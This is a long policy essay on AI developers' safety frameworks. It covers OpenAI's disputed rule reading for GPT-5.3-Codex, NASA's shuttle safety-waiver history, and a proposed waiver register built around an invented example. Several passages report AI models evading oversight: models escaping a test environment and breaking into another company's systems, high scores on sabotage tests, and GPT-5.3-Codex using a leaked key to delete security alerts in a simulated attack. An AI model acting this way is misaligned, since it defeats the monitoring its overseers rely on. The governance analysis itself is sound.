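A week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. Google's framework, as quoted by Gallagher, commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any for the Deep Think update.

Google's first reply, that the existing evaluations applied, implies that no new ones were necessary. Its second, about additional safety tests, implies that Google had done some anyway. Both can be true, and if Google did run additional tests, it may have met its commitment to evaluate the update and failed only to publish the results. The quoted phrase doesn't require publication.

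Gallagher compares the updated mode's test score with Gemini 3 Pro's, which isn't ideal either. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline, because a reasoning mode normally uses more computation on each problem than the standard model. Still, the jump was large enough that Google should be able to say whether it counted as a material increase, and if not, why.

Unlike in the Codex case, the facts here are in doubt. Gallagher's inference that the updated mode was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro is plausible but unproven, so the entry should stay at "disputed", with both replies quoted in order. A dated evaluation report from Google would show whether the tests took place before the launch, and a statement of which model users were getting would confirm or refute Gallagher's inference.

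### The July 2026 questions about OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. According to Nolan, safety experts then asked whether the models had reached Critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, and whether the safeguards for High models were in place.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level.

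Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. He also saw a possible defence, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited were severe enough. This concession makes his allegation more useful to a ledger by identifying the evidence that could refute it.

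OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the Critical level. Its spokesperson said that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. The charge therefore remains graded "alleged with evidence". The keeper should list the promised report as undelivered until it is published, then reconsider the grade.

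In February, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need High safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The July models reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet the condition OpenAI had set. The dispute over the wording therefore no longer offers much of a defence, and the remaining questions are mainly factual ones about which safeguards OpenAI had in place and whether they met its standard. The incident is a reason to doubt that the safeguards worked, but it doesn't prove that they were missing, because good safeguards can fail.

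An entry also has to name the document in force. Fortune treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding under SB 53 in a February article but called it voluntary in one from July. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May. If OpenAI now relies on that document to comply with the law, a breach of the Preparedness Framework in July might have different legal consequences from one in February.

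By 19 August OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These steps show that the company responded to the danger, but they don't establish whether it should already have halted development in July.

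### Recording a new reading of an old rule

Reinterpretations are the hardest entries to record. Comparing framework versions in February would have shown no change, because OpenAI had not edited the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI put its explanation in a system card, a type of document that Zhu excludes from the collection used to measure silent revisions.

It is also unclear when OpenAI adopted the narrower reading. It may have intended that meaning from the start, or settled on it when the broader one became inconvenient. Its published texts don't show which, and the people who wrote the rule may remember their intent differently. Whoever keeps the record can only note when each reading first appeared in public, which for the narrower one was the day the model's system card came out.

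When a developer disputes how its commitment is read, nobody independent decides which reading is right. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, and there is a case for doing the same here, because the developer chose the words and could have clarified them earlier. The objection is that this would penalise companies for writing detailed rules, which offer more to misread than vague ones. Whoever keeps the ledger can leave the dispute open, print the clause with both readings beneath it, and ask a few people who haven't heard of the dispute what they think the clause requires. The claim of ambiguity is weak if nearly all of them choose the same reading, but has merit if they split.

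Zvi, reviewing Anthropic's August report, no longer expects developers to apply their thresholds literally. He expects a company to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it hasn't. He would rather companies honoured their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because advance commitments are meant to guard against that kind of reasoning. If he is right about how companies behave, a list of literal breaches will include some that put nobody at risk.

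When a developer rewrites a rule, readers can at least compare the two versions and judge whether the old one would have applied. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give those attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

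OpenAI's promised clarification would allow the same comparison. If a later Preparedness Framework requires internal safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the keeper should record the revised text under its publication date and link it to the February entry. The new wording would apply from then on and could not settle what the old wording required when GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

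## How NASA granted, counted and reviewed safety waivers

AI developers have mostly explained their exceptions case by case. Throughout the space shuttle program, NASA had a formal procedure that required a written reason, a signature and an entry in a list for each exception. NASA still lost two crews, and investigators examined the procedure closely after both accidents.

### From failure analysis to launch

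After the Challenger accident, a National Academies committee reviewed the shuttle's safety and described failure modes and effects analysis as central to NASA's reliability work. This analysis was the first of six steps in the procedure.

1. Engineers listed the ways each component could fail and worked out what each failure would do to the vehicle.
2. They gave the component a criticality rating. Criticality 1 meant that its failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Criticality 1R meant the same loss, but only if a backup failed too.
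3. They entered the most serious cases in the Critical Items List.
4. For each entry, an engineer wrote a "rationale for retention", the case for flying the part as it was.
5. If the part broke a programme requirement and NASA couldn't redesign or replace it, managers approved a waiver. The most serious requests went from the field centre (Level III) through the shuttle programme office in Houston (Level II) to headquarters in Washington (Level I).
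6. Before each launch, managers held Flight Readiness Reviews. An open problem with critical hardware was a "launch constraint" until engineers had fixed it or could show that it would not occur on that flight.

A 1977 rule required every flight subsystem to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after a failure in it. The rule exempted the main structure, the pressure vessels and the thermal protection system (the heat shield that foam later broke on Columbia).

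### Two waivers for the booster joints

The joints between the segments of the shuttle's boosters each had two O-rings, a primary and a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that in November 1980 NASA gave the joints a rating of 1R, which implied that the backup worked. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody knew whether the backup would seal once the motor had reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure, because the joint bent open as the pressure rose.

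NASA changed the rating to Criticality 1 in December 1982. An engineer at Morton Thiokol, the manufacturer, wrote the case for keeping the design. He cited pressure tests, test firings and the good record of the Titan rocket, whose similar joint had a single ring. He also cited a test as evidence that the second ring would stay in place, a claim that conflicted with the new rating.

A Criticality 1 joint was not fail-safe, so it needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials told the Commission in interviews that NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the programme in Houston, testified that he had expected both seals to work except when the parts fitted together unusually badly. Neither the list nor the waiver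 contained that qualification, so at least one of the people who approved the waiver believed he was accepting a smaller risk than the document described.

The reasoning behind the waiver was also incomplete, because engineers had analysed the shape of the joint but not how cold affected the rubber. In tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985, an O-ring at 50°F had not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes. If the 1983 waiver had had an expiry date, someone might have had to compare that result with the original reasoning.

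The launch constraint of 1985 was a separate exception. On 25 June that year, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its primary ring had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded the ring by 0.171 inches, while the maximum under their model was 0.090. The backup ring had held but was also damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, responded by imposing the launch constraint, which he then waived before each launch.

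Mulloy gave the Commission a technical reason for continuing to fly. The old leak test used too little pressure, so the putty in the joint could hide an O-ring that wasn't sealing. A test at 200 pounds per square inch would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring, but it also left holes through which hot gas could reach the ring. After NASA adopted the higher pressure for the nozzle joints, 88 percent of flights had erosion or escaping gas at those joints, by the Commission's count. Five of the six flights between the constraint and Challenger had signs of heat or erosion on a nozzle O-ring.

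A different joint failed on Challenger, one between two segments of the booster casing. NASA's tracking report for those joints had no similar constraint, although one NASA document described the constraint as covering all O-ring problems. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Commission, argued to Mulloy that if the erosion model had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the other joints too.

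The two exceptions failed in nearly opposite ways. Headquarters approved the 1983 waiver, which then covered every later flight. Managers reviewed the 1985 constraint before each flight, but headquarters and Houston apparently did not know it existed, even though NASA's rules required Mulloy's centre to report it to Houston. Reviewing the constraint often was not enough, because the same project did every review.

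The astronauts were not told either. John Young, who headed their office, called the O-ring joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

### The warning in 2000

The space shuttle Columbia had two serious faults on flight STS-93 in July 1999. Damaged wiring caused a short circuit, and a metal pin came loose inside a main engine and ruptured three of the nozzle's 1,080 cooling tubes. The leak used up extra liquid oxygen, and the engines shut down 0.15 seconds early, but the shuttle still reached orbit.

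NASA then asked a team of experts from the agency, its contractors and the military to review the programme. According to NASA's *Shuttle Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), that flight had more than 500 waivers, many dating from 1988. The team counted 330 waivers of requirements tied to the Critical Items List. Some accepted hardware without the required backup, and others covered ways of failing that engineers discovered later. The programme rarely re-examined or removed a waiver after granting it.

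Managers didn't discuss these waivers at the Flight Readiness Review, because a programme board had already approved them. The team concluded that this made the risks accepted for launch "invisible" to the managers deciding whether to fly. When the team asked how senior managers checked that critical waivers were still safe, the programme replied that it produced no summary charts and that the details were in a database. The database was so hard to use that ten engineers and three inspectors had to read through its records for a week to extract the trend in wiring problems.

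The pin shows another weakness, which a list of waivers would not have revealed because nobody had treated skipping a test firing as a waiver. Engineers used such pins to plug damaged tubes in the engine's fuel injector. They had installed 212 over the years, and 19 had come out during ground tests, nearly always at the first firing. A test firing before flight would therefore have caught most loose pins. NASA had skipped it for ten earlier pins without losing one, and skipped it again for STS-93. Because engineers classed the plug as a "standard repair", managers did not see how often pins had come out. The NASA team thought the programme should have used this record to put the risk at about one in ten.

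### What each count includes

The published numbers of shuttle waivers range from 330 to nearly 6,000. They count different things.

| Number | What it covers | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | Waivers of requirements tied to the Critical Items List, on one flight in July 1999 | NASA's assessment team |
| More than 500 | All waivers on the same flight | NASA's assessment team |
| 1,672 | Waivers for flaws in critical systems at Columbia's last launch, in January 2003 | Florida Today |
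| 3,233 | Criticality 1 and 1R entries that had a waiver in 2003 | The Columbia board |
| Nearly 6,000, or "over 5,000" | Waivers of every kind across the programme before the post-Columbia review | Shuttle officials |
| About 500 | Waivers of every kind left in June 2005 | Shuttle officials |

*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) puts the number of waivers at 1,672, a figure the newspaper Florida Today first published in 2003. That was twice the number in force when Challenger was lost, so the earlier total must have been around 840.

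The Columbia board's figure is almost twice the newspaper's, although both counts concern failures that could destroy the shuttle. The newspaper may have left out items with a backup, or the two sources may have counted duplicates differently. Because a single type of problem could produce hundreds of separate waivers, neither figure shows how many distinct dangers there were. Comparisons are safest within one source.

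The board reported that the Critical Items List had 5,396 entries, of which 4,222 were rated Criticality 1 or 1R. Of those 4,222, 3,233 (77 percent) had waivers. NASA had left more than 36 percent of those waivers (over 1,160) unreviewed for ten years.

Three quarters of the shuttle's most dangerous items needed an exception, so flying with exceptions had become normal. NASA might have been better off with a requirement that the shuttle could mostly meet and a short list of exceptions. The board saw something like this in SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which had clear, achievable requirements and granted very few waivers.

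### Why the records gave so little protection

Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's deputy manager, reviewed the waivers that NASA had accepted before the Columbia accident. In *NASA Internal Memo From Wayne Hale* (2005), he wrote that the programme had granted too many waivers that would last for its whole life, with no plan to meet the requirements again. He added that in too many cases, the schedule was the only reason for accepting a risk that nobody had measured.

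The list also included waivers for parts that no longer flew and for equipment that NASA had since redesigned, so managers had to search through thousands of irrelevant waivers to find the ones that mattered for the next launch. The Columbia board found that only the most expert users could use the waiver section of the problem database effectively.

The National Academies committee found that NASA's basic safety policies were complete and gave the agency a firm foundation. But it judged waiver decisions to be subjective, with few consistent criteria. It also thought the written arguments for retaining a design seemed biased towards proving it safe, and it found no independent, detailed assessment of those arguments.

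The shuttle programme approved its own safety waivers, though it had an interest in flying. NASA's safety staff were supposed to provide a check, but the Columbia board found that they depended on the programme for funding. One safety official in Houston held four overlapping roles, and before each launch he was expected to independently assess his own activities.

A thousand waivers could together add a large risk even if each added only a tiny one, but the board found that no office was responsible for assessing risk above the level of individual subsystems. From 2001 the programme no longer required its contractor to analyse hazards to the shuttle as a whole.

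It is harder to show that the backlog contributed to the loss of Columbia. Foam strikes were mainly a classification problem, because NASA entered them in the problem database only if managers had declared them in-flight anomalies, which hid the full trend. A hazard report on debris already existed, but the programme never challenged it at the key review. A well-maintained list of waivers might not have changed that. The neglected waivers are better evidence of how NASA generally treated accepted risks than of why Columbia was lost.

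### How 6,000 became 500

After the accident, NASA spent two years reviewing its waivers. In June 2005 Hale reported that the number had fallen by about 90 percent, "from over 5,000 to less than 500".

Most of this reduction came from cleaning up records rather than repairing faults. Reviewers found thousands of waivers for parts that no longer flew, systems that had since been redesigned and procedures that no longer applied to the shuttle's missions, as well as some duplicates. A redesign may well have removed a real hazard, but it did so before the review, which only deleted the waiver. Kelly's article opens by describing shuttles with 90 percent fewer known problems, which overstates the result, because deleting a waiver for a part no longer in use doesn't make the next flight safer.

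The cleaning was still useful because it left 500 entries, few enough for managers to read. Hale said they could now review the entries regularly and pay for work to eliminate them. Some of the remaining 500 did not concern the most critical systems, but the number that did was not available at the time.

One clean-up may not be enough. NASA had also purged its waivers after Challenger, but by 2003 the number for critical systems had doubled. Most of the waivers in force that year had been in place since the purge.

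Hale said he asked three questions about each new request. Could staff bring the hardware back into line with the requirement? If not, was there a good technical argument that the hardware was safe, at least for a limited time? And was the requirement itself out of date or too strict? He thought the answer to the last question was very rarely yes.

He also defended the system against critics who treated a high count as a sign of danger. He argued that NASA had more waivers than other organisations because its requirements were stricter and it recorded every departure from them. This is a fair objection to ranking organisations by their number of waivers, since one with few rules will need few exceptions. The complaint about age is still valid, because a waiver that nobody has looked at for ten years is a problem however strict the original rule was.

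### An authority outside the programme

The Columbia board recommended giving an independent technical authority complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them, so that the people responsible for launches would no longer make those decisions. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," as Warwick reported in Flight International.

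The board drew on organisations that already worked this way. In SUBSAFE, a programme manager who wanted to alter a requirement needed approval from both the body with final technical authority and the body that verified compliance. The Navy's nuclear reactor programme kept a history of the reasons for every technical requirement. Such a history helps later engineers judge whether a requirement still matters before they waive it.

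It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks launches for the US Air Force. Rockets in the Air Force programme failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. This comparison alone is weak evidence that independent checking reduces failures, because the two groups could also have differed in their rockets, budgets and experience.

The Diaz Team, an internal NASA review group, accepted the diagnosis and extended it to the whole agency, concluding that NASA's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. NASA did create an independent technical authority, but the early arrangement may have fallen short of the complete control the board had wanted it to have. In his June 2005 memo, Hale wrote that staff brought waiver requests to programme management and that the authority was "consulted" in all cases.

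NASA later set up three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, they have a separate chain of command from the programmes, and both chains lead to the agency's administrator. If the two sides disagree, the dispute goes up a level in each chain.

Some engineers had both programme duties and technical authority, and NASA's *Technical Authority Process* limited what they could approve. They could not decide a waiver on a programme board unless a second engineer without a dual role agreed. NASA's stated principle was that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". The rule addressed the conflict of interest that the Columbia board had found in Houston.

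The new procedures did not make waivers easier to count. Under the project management rules described in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a project could attach several requests to a single waiver before an early formal decision point, but had to submit each request separately after it. One early waiver might therefore cover departures from several requirements.

### The rules in force in 2026

NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) is the current rule for exceptions to the agency's own safety and mission assurance requirements. An exception, commonly called a "waiver" or "deviation", is a documented authorisation not to meet a requirement. Staff must meet every requirement unless they have formally received this authorisation, but NASA calls requests for it "an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements".

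NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance has the authority to approve safety waivers. For most requirements, the chief delegates this power to the safety technical authority assigned to the programme, which NASA (2021) described as a continuation of existing practice. The chief keeps the decision in several areas, including nuclear safety, planetary protection and the standards for spacecraft that carry people. In those areas, the head of the relevant mission directorate must submit the request, which makes a senior official accountable for it.

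The current rule deals with some of the shuttle's problems better than others.

| Problem in the shuttle programme | What the current rule requires |
|---|---|
| The programme approved its own waivers | The chief of safety and mission assurance, or a technical authority with delegated power, approves them |
| Some waivers rested only on the schedule | The request must include a justification, the change in risk, other ways of managing it, and the technical authority's findings |
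| Astronauts did not know about the O-ring joint | If human safety is at stake, the people taking the risk, or their official representatives, must formally agree to it |
| Waivers lasted for the life of the programme | The request must state "when and whether" the programme will comply |
| Nobody added the risks together | The request must give the change in risk from that one exception |

The fourth row leaves a large gap because a programme can answer that it will never comply, and the rule sets no expiry date for waivers and no schedule for reviewing them after approval. The directive itself expires on 21 December 2026 unless NASA extends or replaces it.

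The last row is also only a partial remedy, because an approver who sees the extra risk from one request can't tell how much the programme has already accepted. The waiver rule doesn't require anyone to add up the requests already granted, or to show the total to the managers who decide on a launch. Decisions to accept risk also fall under a separate risk management directive, which runs until April 2027 according to NASA's list of directives.

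### The safety panel's concerns

A waiver system needs people outside the programme who know enough to refuse a request. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, raised doubts about whether NASA has them in its annual report for 2025. Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists technical authority among the agency's most significant challenges, along with staff losses, unstable budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft and services.

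Budget cuts will reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The panel also warned that contracts for commercial services blur accountability for safety. When a company owns the spacecraft and NASA only pays for the flight, it may be less clear whose requirement a fault violates and who has the authority to waive it. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, welcomed the report and said in a NASA statement that it identified areas where the agency had to "raise the bar", including how it structures oversight.

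These warnings are about capacity and don't show that NASA is granting bad waivers. But the shuttle programme had a similar problem before Columbia. The NASA assessment team found that in 1995 the centre responsible for the shuttle's engines and boosters cut its safety support contractors from 150 to 80 and stopped the statistical tracking of problems with the main engines. Four years later, a pin came loose in flight. Pins of that kind had already come loose 19 times in ground tests.

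## Designing a waiver register for an AI developer

A waiver register is a developer's list of the safety requirements it has decided not to meet for now, with a reason, an approver and an expiry date for each. NASA kept similar lists, but they did little good because the people deciding whether to fly seldom looked at them. No AI developer appears to publish a waiver register, though some have published parts of what one would contain. Anthropic's Risk Reports disclose cases where its safeguards differed from the ones it had described, and OpenAI explained its disputed reading of a rule in a note to a system card.

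### Numbering and ranking the requirements

The first step is to turn the framework into a numbered list, which is less work than it sounds. Zhu split version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy into 69 commitments and OpenAI's first framework into 41. A register's list would be shorter because it would leave out statements that the company "may" do something, which need no waiver. A requirement should keep its number when the company rewords it, and the company should never reuse a deleted requirement's number.

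The register also has to list a document with each number. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and its Frontier Governance Framework as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. The same safeguard could therefore appear in both documents in different words, and a waiver from one version may not cover the other.

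The second step is to rank the requirements by the harm that could result if the company doesn't meet them. In the scale below, the ratings 1 and 1R come from NASA. Applying them to an AI developer is a new proposal, and so are the two lower ranks.

| Rank | If the developer doesn't meet the requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing else reliably prevents a catastrophe | Protecting the weights of a model that could guide a novice to a biological weapon |
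| 1R | A second safeguard would also have to fail | A filter for weapons questions, on a model that is also trained to refuse them |
| 2 | The developer might notice a danger too late | Keeping logs of what staff do with a model |
| 3 | Outsiders know less, but the model is no more dangerous | Publishing a test method |

Rank 1R needs the most care. NASA gave the booster joints that rating even though nobody knew whether the backup ring would seal. A developer should use 1R only if it has tested the second safeguard with the first one switched off. Otherwise, it should rank the requirement as 1.

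### What goes into each entry

The closest thing to a published model for a waiver register is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines posted on 28 September 2026. In it, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", though it admits that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is hard.

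According to 卜's summary on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, then sets out both in a dissent report that the training team must answer. A waiver register could use the same process, since each waiver removes something that the safety case relied on.

| Field | What it contains | Where the idea comes from |
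|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Its number, exact words, document and version | Zhu identifies commitments in a similar way; new for waivers |
| Reason | Why the company can't or won't comply now | NASA's current rule |
| Evidence | The change in risk, with the case against granting the waiver | NASA's rule; OpenAI's dissent report |
| Substitute safeguard | What will do the job in the meantime, and what else depends on it | NASA's rule, except for the dependence, which is new |
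| Affected models | Every model the waiver covers, by name | New |
| Approver | A named person outside the team that wants the waiver, and the date | NASA's rule on independent approval |
| Expiry | A date no more than six months away, or the arrival of a new model if that is sooner | New; NASA only asks "when and whether" a programme will comply |
| Closure | How and when the waiver ended | New |

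Six months is an arbitrary limit, chosen because the leading companies release several models a year. A company should have to present new evidence to renew a waiver. A lack of problems so far shouldn't count, because NASA came to accept scorched O-rings by reasoning that way.

The register needs separate codes for waivers that close because the company now meets the requirement, has withdrawn the model or has changed the rule. NASA sharply reduced its number of waivers after the Columbia accident, but mostly by tidying records, which a single total couldn't show.

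A register can't include a departure that nobody knows about. Anthropic's filters were off on its contractors' platforms for nearly a year because of a setting, and no one had decided to accept that risk. When a company finds such a gap, it should record in the register when the gap opened and when it was discovered, and label the gap an exception so that readers don't mistake it for an approved waiver.

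### One review of every open waiver

Before each major release, the people who decide on it should review all open waivers together, which NASA's managers failed to do before flights. The first large-scale use of a model by the company's own staff should count as a major release, since the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about such use.

OpenAI already has suitable points for this review. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. The September guidelines also have features worth copying. As 卜 describes them, the reviewers include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop a training run. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, a plan to pause all affected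 runs takes effect immediately. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case, and the company considers this in performance reviews.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice in late September. They cover one training run at a time, and the summary does not mention a list of requirements the company has waived elsewhere. The new suggestion is to give whoever writes the dissent report the whole register and ask which waivers could go wrong together. The reviewers would then sign a single page showing the number of open waivers at each rank, the expired waivers, and any group of waivers that depends on the same safeguard.

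### A real case: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI says the rule didn't apply when it released this model, so it doesn't accept that it waived anything. A register should have room for that position. A company could file a protective waiver, stating that it doesn't think the requirement applies but recording, in case it does, why it is going ahead and who approved the decision. The entry below shows how such a waiver might have looked, with "blank" wherever the public record appears to have no answer.

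| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Preparedness Framework, version 2: safeguards against misalignment when staff use a High-capability model on a large scale |
| Rank | 1R, as a judgement: the model would have to work against its developers, and the monitoring would have to miss it |
| Reason | OpenAI says it meant the rule only for models that also have long-range autonomy |
| Evidence for | Substitute tests and expert opinion on autonomy; a low rate of covert deception in Apollo Research's tests |
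| Evidence against | No robust test of autonomy; a score of 0.88 out of 1 in Apollo's sabotage tests, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Substitute safeguard | Checks on staff use after the fact |
| Affected models | GPT-5.3-Codex; possibly GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Approver | Blank. The Safety Advisory Group confirmed the finding on autonomy, but it isn't clear who approved internal use without the safeguards |
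| Date of approval | Blank |
| Expiry | Blank |
| Closure | Blank. OpenAI promised clearer wording without giving a date |

The entry should include the sabotage score because OpenAI argues that the model needs fewer safeguards since it can't work alone for long. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo warned that the gains it measured may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do. The score is limited by the shortness of Apollo's tasks. Apollo also told the model to commit sabotage, so the score reflects the model's skill at sabotage rather than its inclination to attempt it.

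In the part about customers and outside attackers who misuse the model's hacking skills, the system card reports the Safety Advisory Group's finding that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That finding isn't an approval of the gap in the internal safeguards, so it would be a mistake to enter the group as the approver.

The next model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, may have needed a renewal of the waiver. OpenAI describes it as its first general-purpose model with protections for High cybersecurity capability, and says the approach builds on the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its system card has a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment. If OpenAI relied on the same narrow reading for this model, the register should record a renewal. If it had installed the safeguards by then, the register should record a closure, which would reflect well on the company.

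### Five measures and an invented register

Suppose a company is about to release a model in September. It has granted nineteen waivers since it began its register, and eight are still open.

| Waiver | Requirement the company isn't meeting | Rank | Age in months | Expiry | Renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-03 | Protection of the weights against theft by staff | 1 | 14 | 2 months ago | 2 |
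| W-07 | An outside attack on the weapons filter | 1R | 11 | In 1 month | 3 |
| W-11 | Live monitoring of AI agents inside the company | 1R | 9 | 1 month ago | 1 |
| W-12 | New tests after every upgrade | 2 | 8 | In 4 months | 1 |
| W-15 | Keeping internal logs for a year | 2 | 5 | In 1 month | 0 |
| W-16 | Publishing a test method | 3 | 4 | In 2 months | 0 |
| W-18 | An outside review of the safety case | 2 | 2 | In 1 month | 0 |
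| W-19 | Safety tests in languages other than English | 2 | 1 | In 2 months | 0 |

- Number open: 8.
- Median age: 6.5 months, halfway between the fourth and fifth youngest.
- Share expired: 2 of 8, or 25 percent.
- Renewals: 7, all of them on the four oldest waivers.
- Waivers per release: the company had nine open in January, nine in May and eight now, an average of 8.7.

The company is renewing the hard waivers while it closes the easy ones. The four oldest have been open at all three releases, and three of them are at rank 1 or 1R. A board that saw only the number of open waivers would miss this and conclude that little had changed, or that things were slightly better.

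The share of waivers that have expired should always be zero, because an expired waiver means that the company is breaking its own rule without anyone's permission. W-03 alone would be reason enough to delay the release. Renewals are the best sign that an exception has become normal. The number of open waivers is the worst basis for comparing companies because strict rules produce more waivers, as Hale pointed out in NASA's defence. A company could easily lower the median age by closing an old waiver and granting the same one the next day, so a replacement should keep the original date.

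### Adding up the risk

NASA's waiver rule doesn't require anyone to assess the combined risk of separate exceptions, which can be surprisingly high. Suppose a company has twenty waivers, each adding an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure. The chance that none of them causes a failure is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82 percent, which leaves about an 18 percent chance of at least one.

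Chance of no failure = 0.99^20 = 0.818

Chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.818 = 0.182, or about 18 percent

Someone who approved these twenty waivers one at a time would have seen a figure of 1 percent each time, and might not have agreed to the combined figure of 18 percent.

The result assumes that the failures are independent, which they seldom are in practice. Even if every individual estimate is right, the chance that at least one of the twenty waivers fails could be anywhere from 1 percent, if they would all fail in exactly the same circumstances, to 20 percent, if no two could ever fail together. At the 1 percent end, any failure would involve all twenty at once.

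The individual estimates may be wrong too, because the people making them usually assume that the other safeguards are working. Suppose a model has a filter and training to refuse, and each independently fails against 10 percent of attacks, so that 1 percent of attacks beat both. A waiver that doubles either failure rate raises this to 2 percent. Adding the two one-point increases gives a total of 3 percent, but with both waivers in force the rate is 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. If the same attacks beat both safeguards, it could be as high as 20 percent.

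One such shared cause was a setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms that switched off both the filters and the logging. The model itself can also be the shared cause. In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off alarms, found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts.

The 18 percent is therefore best used as a warning about approving waivers one by one. The column for what each substitute safeguard depends on is probably more useful than any total. In the invented register, neither W-11 nor W-15 looks alarming alone. Under W-11, the company has no live monitoring, so it checks its agents' activity afterwards. Those checks need the company's logs, but under W-15 it no longer keeps them for a full year.

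### Rewriting the rule instead of waiving it

The main weakness of a register is that a developer can improve its figures by changing a requirement instead of meeting it. If the invented company deleted its rule on live monitoring without switching the monitoring on, waiver W-11 would disappear, the median age of waivers would fall from 6.5 months to 5, and the share that have expired would drop from 25 to 14 percent.

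Companies have good and bad reasons to rewrite a safety rule. Safeguards can use a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. OpenAI is rewriting the same framework that is at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If the new version limits the disputed rule to autonomous models, the change might be a sensible correction, and it would also end the need for a waiver.

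A register can't stop a developer from ending waivers by changing the requirements they apply to, but it can make this visible through two new practices. With each revision, the developer should list the waivers that are no longer needed and close them under the code "requirement changed". For the following year, it should publish its metrics calculated under both the new rules and the old ones.

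They would work best alongside the duty that Zhu proposes. A general statement about a group of commitments can satisfy the current rules in California and Europe. Zhu would have developers list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. In the invented case, with the waiver added, a line might be:

*Requirement 23. Old: live monitoring of all internal agents. New: review of logs within a week. Direction: weaker. Closes waiver W-11.*

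Companies are worst at announcing the changes that can end a waiver. Zhu found that accounts of revisions failed to identify 23 of 31 removals on the strict measure, and six of eight moves to another document or to a list of recommendations. A framework can also contain what amounts to a permanent waiver. Under a footnote in OpenAI's second framework, distilled (smaller imitation), fine-tuned (retrained) or quantised (compressed) versions of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. That may be reasonable for any one model, but OpenAI's list of twelve changes doesn't mention the exemption.

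The duty wouldn't be heavy. The largest revision Zhu studied had 86 material changes, and its drafters presumably knew what they were changing. There would be more arguments about whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. Meta's move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is weaker in one respect and may be stronger in another, and a company would want to call it an improvement. Requiring companies to label mixed changes as both stronger and weaker would settle most such cases. Zhu also warns that companies might comply in form only, for instance by publishing a redline that marks every edit without flagging the important ones.

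### Board, auditor or regulator

Under NASA's current rule, a programme that wants a safety waiver can't approve it itself. AI developers mostly lack an equivalent. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only one of twelve companies to describe an executive risk officer in detail, and that seven scored zero on internal audit. Most of the companies' frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

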